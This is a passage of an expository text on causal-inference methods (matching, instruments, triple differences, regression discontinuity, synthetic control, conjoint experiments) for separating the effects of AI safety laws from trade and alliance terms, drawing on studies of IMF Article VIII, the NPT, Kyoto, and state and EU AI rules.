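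They then checked how much of the drop from 27 points to 13 was due to selection. Their replication of von Stein's model gave an effect of 12.9 points for countries one year past their last restriction. When they assumed no unmeasured selection, by setting both correlations to zero, the effect rose only to 16.4. Other differences between the models mattered more, especially how each allowed for the tendency of recent restrictions to recur. An updated version of Simmons's original model that handled this tendency in the same way as von Stein's gave 12.4 points without any correction for selection.

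For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used *matching*, which compares each signatory with a similar non-signatory:

1. Divide the data into six-year periods for each country. In 66 of these, the country signed in the fifth year. Another 1,634 periods could serve as comparisons.
2. Estimate each period's *propensity score*, the probability of signing given the country's measured characteristics.
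3. Match each signatory to a non-signatory that had restrictions equally often over the first four years and has a similar propensity score.
4. Compare how often the two groups restrict payments in the fifth and sixth years.

Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature and 24.2 points in the following year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second estimate runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large.

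Matching removes only the differences that researchers have measured. Simmons and Hopkins tried to account for political will through related choices, such as whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital or joined the world trade system. They found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, so their estimate doesn't apply to the rest.

The IMF's entry rules create another problem. In one of the matched datasets, about two thirds of the signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed. Since the IMF generally didn't accept countries with restrictions, many had to lift them at about the time they signed. They may have done so in order to join, or a new finance minister may have decided to open the economy and signed the treaty as one step among several. Matching on the previous four years can't distinguish these explanations, because the new policy and the signature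 arrived together, like Norland's law and chip deal.

Neither paper settles how much Article VIII constrained its signatories. Simmons and Hopkins showed that the correction for selection explained little of the gap between the original estimates, but a better measure of political will could still reduce their own estimate. A later matching study by Warren and co-authors found that changes in the executive's partisan orientation also affect compliance, which is another reason to doubt that the treaty's effect is the same everywhere.

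### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the closest precedent for a safety regime tied to alliances and supply controls. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, many countries without nuclear weapons complained that the treaty gave them inadequate security guarantees. Those that had a nuclear power's protection generally got it from a separate alliance.

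*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. This is evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show that the treaty prevented proliferation, because most members might never have built a weapon anyway.

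Statistical studies try to estimate what members would have done otherwise. Another CSIS article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, discusses 13 quantitative studies compiled by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu and describes their results as varied. Its subtitle raises the possibility that the treaty's effect is "a Fundamentally Unidentified Question".

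In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu addressed selection by using countries' records of joining other treaties to infer how willing each country was to make such commitments. They still found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Bleek and Lorber found that countries under a nuclear power's protection were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons of their own.

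To separate the effects of treaty membership and alliance protection, researchers need countries that had one without the other. Japan had American protection for many years before it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, as did West Germany before it ratified in 1975. Sweden was outside any alliance when it ratified in 1970. A regression can therefore include membership and protection as separate variables without relying only on guesses about combinations missing from the data.

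The comparisons are still fragile. Sweden had already given up its plans for a weapon when it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its later restraint is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. Only ten countries are known or believed to have built nuclear weapons, and a few more tried, so a handful of decisions determines the estimates. Nearly every country has now joined. India, Israel and Pakistan, the best-known exceptions, stayed out largely to keep the option of a weapon, so they can't show what a typical member would have done outside the treaty.

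Supply rules are much harder to separate from membership, because access to civilian technology is part of what the treaty offers its members. Exporters also tightened their rules from the 1970s, and countries outside the treaty had the most difficulty buying from them. The treaty's estimated effect therefore combines the promise, the inspections and easier access to civilian reactors.

Inspections and technology sharing could have opposite effects on proliferation. CSIS lists the sharing of sensitive nuclear technology among the factors that researchers have associated with proliferation. A government that copied the inspections without sharing the technology might therefore get a different result. Chips could have a similar double role in an AI package.

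### How an instrument works

Matching and selection models both try to make states that join a treaty comparable to states that don't. Another approach uses an *instrument*, which must affect the outcome only through the policy, as in Huber's work on policy changes.

Suppose the United Nations draws lots among 100 governments and offers 50 of them free help with drafting an AI safety law. Of those offered help, 70 percent pass a law, compared with 30 percent of the rest. A year later, the average safety score is 54 in the first group and 50 in the second. The effect of the law is then

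difference in outcome / difference in adoption = (54 − 50) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 10 points

The offer raised the average score by only 4 points because it changed the decision of only 40 percent of governments. If those governments account for the whole increase, they gained 10 points on average. This estimate doesn't apply to governments that would have legislated anyway, and it assumes that the offer didn't deter any government from passing a law.

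This calculation fails if the offer affects safety by another route. Perhaps the visiting experts also taught developers how to test their models, which raised scores by 1 point in every country that received an offer. That would add 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 points to the estimate. If the offer had raised adoption by only 5 percentage points, the same teaching would have added 1 / 0.05 = 20 points. With a weak instrument, meaning one that barely affects the policy, even a small effect by another route can cause a large error.

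### Kyoto and the International Criminal Court

Estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's effect face a selection problem because countries that expected their emissions to fall had less to lose by accepting a cap. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, therefore looked for a variable that was associated with joining Kyoto but had no separate effect on emissions, and chose membership of the International Criminal Court. Governments that favour international agreements tend to join both, and the court does not regulate emissions.

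The 2011 manuscript of *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* compares averages for 1997–2000 with averages for 2004–2007 in 40 countries. Emissions per person grew by 4 percent in countries with Kyoto commitments and by 20 percent in the others. The manuscript uses membership in the International Criminal Court as an instrument for Kyoto commitments. In a simple comparison, members of the court were 44 percentage points more likely to have one. With the instruments and other controls, Kyoto reduced domestic emissions by an estimated 7 percent or so.

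A country can also lower its domestic emissions by importing steel instead of making it. The manuscript therefore calculates each country's carbon footprint:

footprint = domestic emissions + emissions from making its imports − emissions from making its exports

Kyoto had no detectable effect on carbon footprints, and the best estimate was a rise of about 6 percent. The ratio of net carbon imports to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. Aichele and Felbermayr conclude that Kyoto moved some production abroad and at best had no effect on global emissions. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the footprint estimate supports, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction.

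If factories moved to countries without commitments, they raised emissions in the comparison group, so the 7 percent figure would overstate the cut in committed countries. A study limited to countries with an AI law would count the movement of risky training runs abroad as an improvement in safety.

### Does the court affect emissions only through Kyoto?

Aichele and Felbermayr ruled out membership in the World Trade Organization as an instrument because trade policy can affect emissions directly. They also ruled out other environmental treaties because voters who care about the environment may cut emissions with or without Kyoto.

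The court is a better choice but has a similar problem. A new government that favours international cooperation might join the court, ratify Kyoto and raise fuel taxes in the same year. The study removes permanent differences between countries, such as a long tradition of supporting international law, but not recent changes in a government's attitude. It also controls for European Union membership and the number of other environmental treaties a country has joined. But the regression uses changes over time, so the EU variable picks out only countries that joined the EU during the study. France, a member throughout, has the same value as Japan, which was never a member. If older EU members cut their emissions for reasons unrelated to Kyoto, the study could wrongly attribute those cuts to Kyoto.

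The court also contributes less to the results than the study's abstract suggests. The main estimates also use two other instruments, the court membership of nearby countries and a country's own earlier population growth. Economists often measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, and treat a value below 10 as a warning that it is weak. The F-statistic is 36 for all three instruments together, but only 4.3 for the two based on the court. Population growth by itself gives nearly the same estimates as all three.

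The 7 percent figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that population growth in the 1990s affected later changes in emissions per person only through Kyoto. That is harder to believe than the assumption about the court. Countries with fast-growing populations were often industrialising, which may raise emissions per person quickly whatever treaties they sign. The study controls for national income, which reduces this problem.

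When there are more instruments than policies, researchers can test whether the instruments give compatible estimates. The instruments in the main Kyoto regressions passed this test, but they would also pass if they all skewed the estimates in the same direction. When the researchers left out the eight formerly communist countries, they no longer found a measurable effect on domestic emissions, although carbon imports still rose. The smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect, but the evidence that production shifted abroad is still stronger than the evidence that domestic emissions fell.

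Researchers also disagree about treaties on other pollutants. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* cites one study that found significant reductions in sulphur dioxide under the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, and another, using difference-in-differences, that found none. It also reports that signatories of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, cut their emissions well before the treaty took effect, and gives this as a reason to measure a treaty's effect from ratification. Downs and colleagues took early cuts under the same treaty as a sign that it required little of its members, and the timing of the cuts is consistent with both interpretations.

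### One instrument and two components

For a package, even a perfect instrument may not be enough. Suppose countries in some international club are 50 points more likely than others to pass an AI safety law and 40 points more likely to sign a chip deal. Their safety scores are 6 points higher, and membership has no other effect on safety. If the law adds L points and the chip deal adds T points wherever they apply, with no interaction, then

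0.50 × L + 0.40 × T = 6

One equation can't determine two unknowns, so the law might add 12 points and the chip deal nothing, or the law might add 4 and the deal 10. An analyst who left out the chip deal would calculate 6 / 0.50 = 12 and credit the law with the whole gain.

A second instrument solves the problem if it affects the two components in different proportions. Perhaps in some countries a safety bill failed because the parliamentary session ended, while the chip talks went on almost as before. If finishing in time raised the share of countries with a law by 50 points, the share with a chip deal by 10 points and the average score by 3, then

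0.50 × L + 0.10 × T = 3

The two equations together have one solution, L = 4 and T = 10. If the second instrument had instead changed adoption by 25 and 20 points, its equation would be the first one divided by two and would add no information.

Many obvious instruments for AI safety laws would fail in this way. A government's closeness to Washington, liking for international agreements and G7 membership could all make both a safety law and a chip deal more likely. The Kyoto study's instrument has the same limitation. If governments that joined the court also adopted other climate policies in those years, the estimate includes the effects of those policies.

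### Averaging the results of many treaties

When studies disagree, researchers can average their estimates in a *meta-analysis*. The broadest one on treaties is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). As Hoffman explained on Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. The meta-analysis used the 82 higher-quality evaluations.

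Hoffman and colleagues found that trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security did not. They also make an exception for treaties with enforcement mechanisms, and doubt the value of treaties outside trade and finance that lack them. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, says more cautiously that enforcement mechanisms "could" make other kinds of treaty more effective.

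The finding on enforcement agrees with Downs and colleagues' theory, but governments don't add enforcement at random. A government that intends to comply loses little by accepting penalties for noncompliance, so treaties with penalties may attract more reliable members. Trade agreements also often have formal procedures for settling disputes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of a treaty's subject matter. Francois and colleagues found no significant improvement from enforceable environmental clauses in their study of trade agreements.

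Pooling also can't remove a bias that the studies share. If every study overstates a treaty's effect by 5 points because the countries that joined were already improving, the average of 82 studies will also be about 5 points too high. Its confidence interval will be narrower than those of the individual studies, so the wrong answer will look more certain. The bias can also run in the other direction, because a treaty that works may seem useless if the countries with the worst pollution are the most eager to join.

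An average across subjects is difficult to interpret even if every study in it is sound. A treaty on tariffs and a treaty on torture have no common unit of success, so researchers must convert the results to a shared scale. Tariff cuts affect prices directly, and customs offices record the resulting trade. Torture is hidden, and a treaty that improves monitoring may increase the number of recorded cases, as California's reporting duty may do for AI incidents. Some of the difference between trade treaties and the others could therefore come from how well researchers can measure the outcomes.

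### What carries over to AI

The San Francisco Declaration has no enforcement procedure and calls for its signatories to protect technology they already wanted to protect. By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, compliance should be high and the change in behaviour small. A better test of any future AI agreement is whether it requires something a signatory's developers are not already doing, such as delaying a release until an outside body has tested the model.

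The IMF's screening of members is most relevant to the 2023 proposal for an international body to certify countries' AI regulation and tie market access to the certificate. Governments would have to improve their rules before certification, and some would have intended to regulate anyway. Records of why each government applied and what it had planned before the scheme existed would help show how much of the improvement the scheme caused.

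Under the Kyoto Protocol, as with AI regulation, governments make the commitment but companies have to change what they do, and companies can move. A developer with data centres in several countries could move a training run much more easily than a company could relocate a power station or steelworks. A trained model can also be copied, unlike the uranium and reactors that nuclear suppliers control, so restrictions on chips may limit who can train a model but not who can later use it.

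Researchers studying AI regulation also have nothing like the official energy statistics in the Kyoto study or Simmons's three decades of data on payment restrictions. Timing makes the effects harder to separate too, because Japan's AI law and its tariff terms arrived together, whereas it had American protection for many years before it joined the NPT.

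## Natural experiments with AI and data rules

Researchers can most easily separate the effect of an AI law from the effects of trade and alliance terms when the law changes and the terms don't. Such an episode is a *natural experiment* if events outside their control produce a comparison they might have designed themselves.

A legislature might postpone an AI law while a trade deal stays in force. Comparing outcomes with and without the law would estimate Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), the law's effect in a country that already has the terms. A government might instead withdraw an export rule while its partners keep their AI laws, which would show the terms' effect in countries that already have a law. The United States did this when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but most companies did not yet have to comply, so there was little change to study.

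The third possibility is a law passed by a body that can't make treaties. The clearest case is American states, which the US Constitution forbids from doing so. The federal government also sets tariffs and chip-export limits for all of them, so different trade deals can't explain a difference between two states.

### Three state laws and one group of developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. California's came first, and it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*). With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

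Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York replaced its original definition of a large developer, which was based on computing power, with California's revenue threshold. The state also cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent outsider, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

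| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Sept 2025 | March 2026 (final version) | July 2026 |
| In force | Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027; frameworks and audits from Jan 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
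| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The laws don't divide developers into treated and untreated groups, which limits what a panel study can learn from their different starting dates. Each law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

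Suppose California's law raised every large developer's disclosure score by 10 points in 2026. When New York's law starts in January 2027, the developers publish much the same documents and their scores don't change. An analyst would conclude that New York's law had no effect, even if it would have added the same 10 points had California not acted first.

The duties that differ between states are more promising. By January 2028, large developers will have published frameworks under California's law for two years, and the Illinois audits will be new. If developers then start keeping more of the promises in their frameworks, and no new chip deal or alliance begins at the same time, the audits are a plausible cause. However, unless some large developers stop serving Illinois, all of them will have an audit duty, leaving no comparison group.

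### Federal pressure and the White House accord

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's law took effect three weeks later, so it has been under the threat of a federal challenge from the start. Developers that expect the courts to strike down a law may do only the minimum to comply, which would make the estimated effect smaller than that of a legally secure law.

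Congress could also pass a federal law that displaces the state laws, which is called *pre-emption*. California's act has a clause that yields to federal law in that case. Earlier attempts failed, and Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If pre-emption ended all three laws on one day, researchers could study what developers stopped doing. A court order against only one law would be less informative, because the other two would still require most of the same conduct.

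A voluntary agreement further complicates causal estimates. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, assessments by independent auditors, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

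The accord came three months before the New York and Illinois laws take effect and covers many of the same developers. If the signatories hire auditors in 2027 because of the accord, the Illinois audit duty will appear to change little in 2028. But Illinois had already passed its law when they signed, so they may have promised audits partly because the law was going to require them anyway.

The accord came with a commercial element. At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). If federal agencies make construction easier, developers will have both a new safety promise and more computing power.

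### State rules on AI in election campaigns

State laws on AI-generated campaign material give researchers more to compare, because a candidate usually runs in only one state. Twenty-six states passed such laws between 2019 and 2025. Twenty-four require a label on certain AI-generated content, and the other two, Texas and Minnesota, prohibit it. Most of the laws apply only to deceptive content, and many apply only in the months before an election.

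*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, November 2026) covers 12,977 candidates who ran for office between 2023 and 2025. The study uses text and images from campaign websites, emails and posts on X. A commercial program estimated how much of the text AI had written, and a language model judged whether each image was AI-generated. The researchers combined the results into a score from 0 (no AI-generated content) to 1 (entirely AI-generated). The average for most types of race was around 0.06.

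The two-way fixed effects regression compares candidates in the same state before and after its law, relative to candidates elsewhere in the same years. It also adjusts for party, funding and whether the candidate already held the office. Only 14 states changed their legal status during the study in a way that allowed this comparison.

| Candidates | Number | Estimated effect of a law on the score | 95 percent confidence interval |
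|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | 0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

These estimates are on a transformed scale, but the transformation hardly changes scores this small. The estimate for all candidates is therefore compatible with a law that eliminates nearly all AI-generated content and with one that increases it by more than a third, so it is weak evidence that the laws had no effect.

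The federal result can draw on few before-and-after comparisons, though it looks stronger because its interval excludes zero and the estimated reduction is more than half of the average score. Nearly all the federal candidates in the data ran in November 2024, when every candidate in a state was under the same rules. A before-and-after comparison also needs a federal election in the same state under different rules, and the only federal races in 2023 and 2025 were nine special elections to the House of Representatives.

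Those elections took place in Arizona, Florida, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Utah and Virginia. Judging by the study's list of laws, only Utah had one federal election in the data before its law and another after it. The federal estimate therefore seems to depend on two Utah candidates from 2023. Gueorguieva and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by clustering the data by state, which usually makes the intervals much too narrow when a single state supplies the change. They also ran the regression nine other ways, but that can't fix the problem if every version relies on the same state.

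A second regression, with looser controls for differences between states, gives the opposite sign. In it, candidates under a labelling law had slightly more AI-generated content than candidates with no law, and candidates under a prohibition had even more. This may be because states where campaigns already used AI heavily were quicker to regulate it.

Gueorguieva and colleagues say their estimates aren't evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. They also measure the amount of AI-generated content, which most of the laws don't restrict. A campaign could label every deceptive image, as its state requires, without making fewer of them.

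The study also measured disclosure, which is closer to what the laws require. Only one campaign website mentioned that it contained AI-generated content. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked 505 posts with images that their model had identified as AI-generated, and found no labels. Some of those images may not have needed a label, because the researchers didn't judge which were deceptive. None of these measures shows whether voters were better protected from deception.

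### Duties in force and duties postponed

The European Union's AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the new dates.

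In Europe, companies that make general-purpose AI models already have new duties, while the duties for companies that make high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The same trade agreements apply to both groups. A *triple difference* uses this difference in timing by calculating one difference-in-differences for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, then subtracting the second from the first.

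The table gives invented changes in average disclosure scores from the year before August 2025 to the year after. "Elsewhere" means developers that don't sell in the European Union.

| | European Union | Elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (duties in force) | +18 | +8 | 10 |
| High-risk systems (duties postponed) | +7 | +3 | 4 |

The triple difference is 10 − 4 = 6 points. If duties that haven't started can't affect high-risk systems, something else in Europe must have caused their extra 4 points, perhaps the trade framework that the European Union and the United States announced in August 2025. Subtracting those 4 points removes that influence from the estimate for general-purpose models.

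This comparison works only if everything apart from the duties would have affected general-purpose models and high-risk systems equally. The August 2025 framework makes that doubtful because it covers chips, and training a general-purpose model takes far more chips than building a high-risk system such as software that ranks job applicants. If the framework raised scores by 9 points for general-purpose models and by 4 for high-risk systems, the duties added 1 point, not the estimated 6.

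Early preparation would cause the opposite error. For most of the year after August 2025, makers of high-risk systems couldn't be sure of a delay, and some will have prepared for the original deadline. If 3 of their 4 extra points came from this preparation, only 1 came from outside influences, and the duties for general-purpose models added 9 points. Many high-risk systems also run on general-purpose models, so better documentation of the models may improve that of the systems.

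The Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems while a trade deal stayed in place. Researchers could check whether makers of these systems cut back their preparations once a delay looked likely, compared with developers of general-purpose models, whose duties were not postponed. This comparison would estimate the effect of expecting a law to apply soon. But the European Union joined Pax Silica in June 2026, a month before the Omnibus took effect, so the estimate could include some of the effect of joining. The delay was also not random, because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

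A better opportunity may come in December 2027, when the treatment and comparison groups will switch. High-risk systems will gain new duties, and general-purpose models will have had theirs for more than two years. If trade and chip terms don't change that winter, a triple difference could estimate the effect of the high-risk rules on any outcome researchers have measured by then, which might include incidents as well as disclosure.

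### Thresholds in computing power and revenue

The state laws treat a developer with revenue of $501 million differently from one with $499 million, although the two companies may be nearly identical. A *regression discontinuity* design compares units just above such a threshold with units just below it. It suits packages well, because tariffs, chip limits and alliances don't change when a company's revenue passes $500 million.

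The comparison has to use companies close to the threshold. Suppose disclosure scores rise by 1 point for every $100 million of revenue, even without the law, and the law adds 6 points. A company with revenue of $510 million will score about 6 points more than one with $490 million, which is close to the law's true effect. A company with $700 million will score 10 points more than one with $300 million, but 4 of those points come from size. With enough companies on both sides of the threshold, an analyst can estimate the effect of size and subtract it. If the nearest companies have revenues of $50 million and $20 billion, the estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about how disclosure increases with size between those two points.

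Frontier AI looks more like the second case. The large-developer rules apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and few companies with revenue near $500 million can afford such a training run. The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so the AI divisions of the largest technology companies are far above the revenue threshold.

Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations today, although Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be well above the threshold. Developers also choose how much computing power to use, so one that wanted to avoid the law could stop just short of the threshold. Companies just below it would then include those most eager to avoid regulation, and would no longer be comparable to companies just above it. Revenue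 is harder to control precisely, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a framework.

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and models with systemic risk carry additional duties. This threshold is ten times lower than the American states' and within reach of more developers, so it may offer more cases to study. Because the three American states chose identical thresholds, a developer that becomes large from 2027 will face duties in all three at once. A comparison at the threshold would therefore estimate the laws' combined effect and could not separate the effect of each.

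### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. Other European Union members kept access throughout. Because they share Italy's trade policy, a change in trade terms can't explain a sudden difference between Italy and the other members.

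To study how the ban affected productivity, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a platform for sharing code, in Italy and other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks increased, which probably helps explain the recovery.

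Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and reports more mixed results. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban's average effect therefore depends on how experienced the programmers in the sample are.

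*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied how investors reacted to the ban. Share returns were about 9 percent lower at Italian companies more exposed to generative AI than at those less exposed. This is evidence of what investors expected the ban to cost the more exposed companies, not of how much anyone invested in AI.

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT was a good natural experiment because it was sudden and affected one country, but productivity and share prices don't measure whether it made ChatGPT safer or protected Italians' data. Four weeks was also too short to observe many of the changes a permanent safety law is supposed to cause, such as better testing before release.

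### LinkedIn's restriction in Hong Kong

In August 2024, LinkedIn began to train its AI models on members' data in most of the world. It stopped using data from Hong Kong on 11 October 2024, after the territory's privacy commissioner raised concerns, and resumed on 3 November 2025. The company imposed no such restriction in Singapore.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets*, compared companies in Hong Kong and Singapore for a year before and a year after the restriction. Staff turnover in Hong Kong rose by about 15 percent relative to Singapore. Job advertisements stayed up 3.4 days longer, from an average of 31 days, and the share that led to a hire fell by 1.4 percentage points, from about 25 percent. The effects were larger for small companies and those that relied more on recruitment platforms. The study measures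 the efficiency of the job market and doesn't estimate what members gained in privacy.

The strongest evidence is that successful hires increased again after LinkedIn resumed using the data. Something else in Hong Kong might have harmed hiring in October 2024, but it is less likely to have also disappeared in November 2025. Researchers could look for the same pattern when a court suspends an AI law and later restores it.

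The study's baseline makes its main estimate harder to interpret. LinkedIn had used members' data for only about two of the twelve months before the restriction. In the other ten, neither Hong Kong nor Singapore had AI models trained on local members' data. The estimate therefore mostly compares a year when neither city had these models with a year when only Singapore did. If the effect is real, much of it may be because outcomes improved in Singapore, not because they worsened in Hong Kong.

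Chen and colleagues also used a discontinuity design with a date as the threshold. Turnover fell in both cities immediately after August 2024, by roughly 30 percent of its overall average. That is a very large response to a change in how a website trains its models. Both cities changed at once, so there was no comparison group, and an ordinary seasonal lull in hiring could produce the same pattern.

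The main regressions have hundreds of thousands of observations but only two job markets, and clustering by company doesn't account for events that affect a whole city. Chen and colleagues responded by adding Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as comparisons and by rerunning the analysis as if other places had received the restriction, and they report consistent results. Five markets are still very few, because if the test assigns the restriction to each market in turn, the market that actually received it would have the most extreme result one time in five by chance.

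### Synthetic control, step by step

When only one country adopts a policy, no single neighbour may resemble it closely enough. The *synthetic control* method builds a better comparison from several countries:

1. Choose an outcome and a list of countries that didn't adopt the policy, called the donors.
2. Give each donor a weight of zero or more, with all the weights adding up to 1, so that the donors' weighted average follows the adopter's outcome as closely as possible before the policy.
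3. Keep the same weights after the policy starts. The weighted average is now an estimate of what would have happened without the policy.
4. Subtract that average from the adopter's actual outcome.
5. Repeat the procedure for each donor, as if it had adopted the policy. If many donors show gaps as large as the adopter's, the result could easily be chance.

In this example, a half-and-half mixture of two donors matches Norland exactly for three years.

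| Year | Donor P | Donor Q | Half P, half Q | Norland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 34 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 55 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 (package in force) | 60 | 40 | 50 | 64 |

The two donors together predict a score of 50 for Norland in year 4, although neither resembles Norland by itself. Norland scored 64, so the estimated effect is 14 points.

The close match is evidence about what Norland's score would have been without the package, Y(0,0), but not about its score with the law alone, Y(1,0), because neither Norland nor its donors ever had the law without the trade and alliance terms. The 14 points are therefore still the effect of the whole package.

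The best-known application has the same limitation. In 1988, California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and used some of the money for anti-smoking education. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) compared California with a weighted average of Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah, chosen from 38 possible comparison states. By 2000, cigarette sales were about 26 packs per person lower in California than in the weighted average. Relative to how closely the two had matched before the law, this gap was larger than that of any of the 38 other states, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1 in 39. But the estimate covers the whole programme, and a state that copied only the tax might have got a different result.

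To isolate the law's effect, an analyst would need donor countries that adopted the same trade and alliance terms at about the same time but had no such law. Their weighted average outcome would estimate Y(0,1), and the gap between the treated country's outcome and that average would estimate the law's effect when the terms are in place. For South Korea, the candidate donors are Britain and perhaps Malaysia. With only two donors, South Korea would have the largest gap one time in three by chance, so even a large estimated effect would be unconvincing.

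A single year's gap is also an unreliable measure of a policy's effect, because it includes random variation that adding more donors can't remove (Bai and Wang, 2026, *Causal Inference Using Factor Models*). Norland's score might have been 3 points higher in year 4 even without the policy, because one developer happened to publish a long report.

Their alternative assumes that a few common trends, such as growing public concern about AI, affect every country to different degrees. It estimates how strongly the adopter responded to each trend before and after the policy. Suppose public concern stands at 10 units, and each unit added 0.8 points to Norland's score before the policy and adds 1.2 after it. The systematic effect of the policy is then (1.2 − 0.8) × 10 = 4 points.

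Bai and Wang applied this method to California's tobacco programme and to German reunification. Their results were broadly consistent with those from synthetic control and included formal confidence intervals. The method can work with a single adopter, but it needs many untreated countries and a long record before and after the policy. If a chip deal began in the same quarter as an AI law, the method would still estimate only their combined effect on how Norland responds to public concern.

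## Survey experiments and case histories

Researchers can't make a government pass an AI law without the chip deal that came with it, but they can describe the law without the deal to thousands of people and ask what they think. The answers measure support for each part of a package, not that part's effect on AI safety. In case histories, researchers use letters, minutes and the order of events to find out why a government acted, which they usually have to assume in statistical comparisons.

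### Randomising the parts of a package

A *conjoint experiment* shows respondents two invented policy proposals side by side and asks which they prefer. Every proposal has the same list of features, called attributes, and a computer picks the version of each attribute at random. In a study of Norland's package, one attribute could be whether the proposal includes a safety law, and another whether it includes a chip deal. The computer would draw them separately, so the law would appear without the deal about as often as with it. This design would ensure positivity, which fails in the real data on AI packages.

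The table gives invented results, as the share of the time that respondents chose each combination over its rival.

| | No chip deal | Chip deal |
|---|---|---|
| No safety law | 40% | 45% |
| Safety law | 50% | 65% |

The law adds 10 points without the deal and 20 points with it, so its *average marginal component effect* is 15 points. In general, this effect is the change in the probability that people choose a proposal when one attribute changes, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes in the experiment.

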